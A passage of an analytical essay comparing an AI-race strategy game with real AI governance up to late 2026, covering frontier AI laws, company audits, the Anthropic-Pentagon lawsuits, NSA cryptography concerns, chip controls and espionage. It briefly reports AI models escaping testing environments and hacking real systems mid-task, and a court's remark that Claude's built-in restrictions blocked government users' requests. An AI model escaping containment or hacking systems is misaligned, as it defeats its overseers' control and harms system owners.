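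On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry credited the letter when Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed their training pauses. Roon, an online commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, asked whether the pauses were a success for the letter, but wanted the companies to act next time before they lost control of anything.

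The game could not produce such a letter because its researchers are units that a team assigns to projects, with no way to object.

Amodei's November essay proposes a law with five parts:

1. Companies would assess the risks of their new models.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test and audit them.
3. Evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's.
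4. Speed limits would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance.
5. The government could slow the most advanced development as a whole.

Under the speed limit, a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. To slow the frontier as a whole, the government could limit the computing power companies use for AI research, or block the training and deployment of models with inadequate safeguards. Johnson reported that Amodei prefers the second option because it gives companies a reason to build safer systems. On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

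Amodei still rejects a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. His strategy is a "Race to the Top", in which a leading company adopts good practices and competition makes the others follow. Amodei admits that staying in the lead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz thinks the benefits don't justify this acceleration, because even Anthropic's best practices are woefully inadequate and Amodei concedes that the strategy still works to some extent from second place. On the day of Anthropic's stock market debut, more than 100 people gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company.

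Some of the auditing has already begun. Anthropic has given "employee-like access" to its models to evaluators from SecureBio, Accenture and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other groups in November 2026. This is more than most company teams did, and it departs from the pattern of giving audits low priority. But the companies chose these evaluators themselves and can remove confidential information before publication. No law yet requires the arrangement Amodei proposes.

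The 2020 paper anticipated this better than the 2025 one. Players in the early games cooperated more readily when they could all see a common threat, such as a major accident. In the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped from internal testing environments, and some hacked into real systems while pursuing a task. The most concrete steps came after these accidents, as did Anthropic's November delay, although Amodei says the delay was proactive.

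### The companies that the game left out

The company teams in the 43 games played as large, established companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft, Tencent and Baidu. The designers chose Microsoft mainly because it had invested in OpenAI, and they assumed the partnership would last. Start-ups had no goals of their own and appeared only as outside shocks. But by 2024 the designers could see that start-ups were also building the best-performing products.

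This was a serious omission, since OpenAI and Anthropic made many of the decisions described above. They paused training, invited outside evaluators in and published the policies that depend on rivals. A large company with other profitable businesses may judge such choices differently from one whose whole business is AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also say that Altman's growing role at OpenAI would have been hard to model.

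The game also underestimated the importance of open models, such as Meta's Llama models and those of the French start-up Mistral. Teams often stole model weights, but developers of open models let anyone download theirs. If a company holds back a powerful model for safety reasons, an open model with similar abilities may appear some months later, and nobody can recall it once people have downloaded it. Players could publish their research, but the game gave little attention to companies whose strategy was to release whole models.

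### Was the game too fast?

The designers' own estimates of AI progress were slower than the game's pace, and other forecasters also expected slower progress. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, experts and professional forecasters in a 2022 tournament underestimated both AI capabilities and computing power in their forecasts for 2024 and 2025.

AI progress since then has resembled a game in which the technology advances quickly. When Anthropic wrote its first safety policy in 2023, language models were mostly chat programs. By February 2026 they could browse the web, write and run code, operate computers and take long sequences of actions, Anthropic noted. That month Anthropic judged that its Claude Opus 4.6 model could not yet fully automate entry-level AI research, but found it increasingly difficult to be sure. The policy it published two weeks later set a threshold for dramatically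 faster research, defined as AI that could achieve in one year two years of progress at the average rate of 2018 to 2024. By November the company said it met this threshold, Constantin reported, and Google DeepMind credited the latest advance in its Gemini models to AI's help in improving AI. In the game, breakthroughs also make later breakthroughs easier.

The designers deserve only limited credit for the pace because they chose it for the sake of the game rather than as their best estimate.

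RTAI has not arrived, since no AI system has yet changed society as much as farming or the steam engine did. In 2024 the facilitators thought that generative AI might be starting to have effects comparable to those of electricity or the internal combustion engine, which they rank a step below RTAI. A game that began in 2020 and lasted four to six turns would end between 2028 and 2032, and its players would have finished only about three turns by December 2026.

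## How governments behaved after 2020, compared with the government teams

### Laws that came late

Government teams usually reacted to problems that AI had already caused. Real governments have mostly done the same, at least in their public laws. In early December 2026 the US still had no binding federal law on frontier AI (the most capable models), although members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

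Some states have acted instead. California's governor vetoed a strict bill on 29 September 2024, five days before the preprint appeared, and signed a milder one a year later. Since January 2026 that law, SB 53, has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the act gives developers with over $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report an incident, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

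The European Union started earlier, with the European Commission proposing the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Lawmakers added most of the rules for general-purpose models later, and those rules began to apply in August 2025. That November the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, by up to 16 months. The standard game has no EU team, so it could not show a large regulator acting early and then slowing down.

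The game matches this record fairly well, and most of these events came after October 2024. But anyone who knew the history of regulation could have predicted without the game that AI laws would come late. Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out that car regulation took roughly a century to bring deaths close to their lowest level, and that social media went unregulated for over a decade. The designers had also built this pattern into the game's rules.

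The facilitators also suggested that governments might grow complacent after acting firmly on AI, and that perhaps only a "warning shot", such as a serious accident, would get their attention back.

### A change of president

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and to share the results of safety tests. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In the game, too, a Republican president who replaced a Democrat tended to abandon the previous strategy. The revocation came three and a half months after the preprint, but it is little evidence of the facilitators' foresight because the Republican platform had promised it in July 2024.

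In March 2025 Gruetzemacher told Axios that AI races in the game were "very sensitive to changes of power in the United States", and that things were "really not looking good" for responsible development. He was closer to right when he added that safety could sometimes remain a priority if a government treated it as part of national security.

In June 2026 the Trump administration cited security concerns and asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. This was the first time the US government had asked a company to restrict a model before launch, according to *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026). On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026)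 describes the accord as voluntary. The White House's AI task force adopted its charter in October (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026). In December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to meet January deadlines for control standards and board reviews (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026).

Biden obtained voluntary commitments from seven companies in July 2023. In little more than three years, the federal government went from voluntary promises to compulsory reporting, dropped the reporting, and returned to voluntary promises with deadlines. Players portrayed Republican presidents in very different ways, which the facilitators took as a sign of how uncertain the real outcome was. Their interpretation was sensible, because Trump's own policy changed a great deal within 20 months.

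The timing also fits the suggestion about warning shots. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview, a model it said could reshape cybersecurity. That summer, models from several companies escaped from testing environments. The accord came soon afterwards, though this doesn't prove that the accidents caused it.

### A company that refused

In "quite a few" games, US companies agreed to develop autonomous weapons in return for government resources, while in others they refused. Real companies responded in both ways in February 2026.

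Anthropic's contracts prohibited the use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept that language, and Anthropic refused on the 26th, according to the court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The government then labelled the company a supply chain risk. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to Fortune's *Judge* (2026).

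In the game, a dice roll may decide a company's lawsuit against the government. Anthropic has so far won one ruling and lost one in its lawsuits. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising the government. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case under a 2018 procurement law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, explains that the majority thought the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over the company's support for AI regulation. The court also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

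Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. It argued that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On 20 November Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

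US government teams very rarely invoked the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The facilitators thought that by the late game, companies had grown too rich and influential for a government to try it. Real officials turned to the law much earlier. Biden used it for the reporting rules in his 2023 executive order on AI, and Pentagon officials threatened to use it against Anthropic in February 2026. No administration has nationalised an AI company. The closest one has come was buying about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025.

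The White House signed its accord with Anthropic four days after the appeals court upheld the Pentagon's ban on the company. The game also doesn't allow for one department punishing a company while another works with it, because the whole US government is played by two or three people who plan together.

### The NSA and cryptography

The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects US government systems, is part of the Defense Department but has worked closely with Anthropic. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told the agency that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause this work, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the research.

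The companies replied on 5 December in a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had restricted access to the findings and were not publishing their methods. They announced no pause, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They promised to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, which the weaknesses do not affect, by mid-2027.

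Two days later Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, relayed a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused the work. The NSA was considering rules that could require security clearances and let it see any findings first.

If that report is right, three rivals stopped a line of research at the government's request before anyone was known to have misused it. Few government teams managed anything similar. VandeHei also writes that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, in what he likens to "a secret regulatory regime". These accounts are the best evidence against the game's picture of slow, reactive government, but they are all recent and come largely from unnamed sources. The agency also learned of the problem from the companies.

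The public warning was also messy. On 2 December the NSA called for faster encryption upgrades, while US agencies said in a separate statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that even security experts struggled to judge how serious the problem was, and that cryptocurrencies plunged.

In their preprint, Gruetzemacher and colleagues warned that people with only public information would probably have a limited or flawed picture of what was going on. A comparison based on published laws may therefore miss secret activity and make governments look less active than they are.

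### Chips and national blocs

In the games, losing access to chips slowed AI development but did not stop it. China usually caused the disruption by blockading or invading Taiwan, whereas in reality the US caused it through export controls.

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and it tightened the rules a year later. In January 2025 it added limits covering most of the world, but the Trump administration scrapped them that May before they took effect. Trump blocked Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with the earlier rules, in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. In December he said Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200 if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The game's idea that US policy swings between presidents is too simple, since Trump changed direction twice in a year.

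The controls held Chinese companies back somewhat. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. Even so, DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, a model that came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model, and Chinese developers have since stayed within months of the American leaders. This matches the game, and most of the evidence came after the preprint. But nobody can observe how fast Chinese AI would have advanced without the controls, so it is harder to establish that they slowed it than that they did not stop it.

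The national blocs have been looser than in the game. US companies now build on Chinese models because the models are cheap and easy to adapt. A report by the Republican chairs of two House committees names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs want to bar such models from federal contract work.

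The players representing the Chinese government and its company often planned as one team. Real Chinese companies follow the state's direction, but their interests can differ from the state's. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told the country's largest technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips, which some of them had been preparing to order in large numbers.

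### Espionage

Theft of algorithms or model weights was among the most common events in the games, and real cases are easy to find. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential files about the company's AI chips and supercomputers to a personal account in 2022 and 2023, while secretly working with two Chinese technology companies. A jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. Although the conviction came after the preprint, the theft and the first charges came before it, so the case is not a successful forecast.

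In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and of training their own models on its answers. This technique, called distillation, transfers some of a model's abilities without theft of its weights, so protecting the weights does not prevent it. Anthropic's accusation does not establish that the Chinese state directed the companies.

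Neither case involved stealing the weights of a leading model, which was the kind of theft that most often changed how a game ended. Successful spies try to leave no public record, so its absence from these cases is only weak evidence that such theft is rare.

### Attacks on AI projects

No state is publicly known to have attacked a rival's AI project to stop it from finishing first. The closest case was in March 2026, when Iranian drones damaged Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. But Iran was retaliating in a war with the US and Israel, and nobody was about to deploy RTAI.

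China has not invaded or blockaded Taiwan either, but its forces rehearsed a blockade of the island's main ports on 14 October 2024, ten days after the preprint appeared, and held another large exercise in December 2025. Beijing described both exercises as warnings against Taiwanese independence, whereas players in the game invaded mainly for the chip factories.

The facilitators worried that an invasion of Taiwan could hurt Western AI more than their games had assumed, because new chip factories in Arizona were running late. The first factory began volume production at the end of 2024, but Taiwan still makes most of the world's advanced chips.

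The game's forecast about the use of force has not yet been tested. Most attacks in the games came near the end, a stage the real world has not reached, so six peaceful years are what the game would lead us to expect.

### Talks, and whether China is the steadier party

The facilitators thought the best chance of a good ending was to recognise the problem early, build trust over years and then agree on a treaty with rigorous verification. The US and China have made a small start. In November 2023 both signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI risks issued at a summit in Britain, and in May 2024 their officials held a first meeting on AI in Geneva. Six weeks after the preprint, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. None of these steps limits AI development or lets either country inspect the other's work.

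Later summits have not filled the gap. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the final declaration, but the US and Britain did not. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office says that Andy Burnham will use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and disclosure of risks. The US and China both belong to the G20. If the compact succeeds, it will count against the designers' choice to leave other countries out of the standard game.

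The China team was usually more consistent and more careful about safety than the US team. The real governments' behaviour partly fits this pattern. China has had binding national rules on public generative AI services since August 2023, though they deal largely with content. In July 2025 it proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. That September, a White House official told the UN that the US rejected centralised global governance of AI. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival, and China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation.

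Some evidence points the other way. China suspended nuclear arms-control talks with the US in July 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan. Two months later it declined to endorse principles on military AI that about 60 countries, including the US, had accepted. Its cabinet, the State Council, listed a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out of the 2025 plan.

China has changed its public position less often than the US has, but that does not necessarily make its position safe. In the game, the players' version of the Chinese government often reduced the risks of its country's most advanced systems as far as it could. There is no public evidence that the real government is doing the same.
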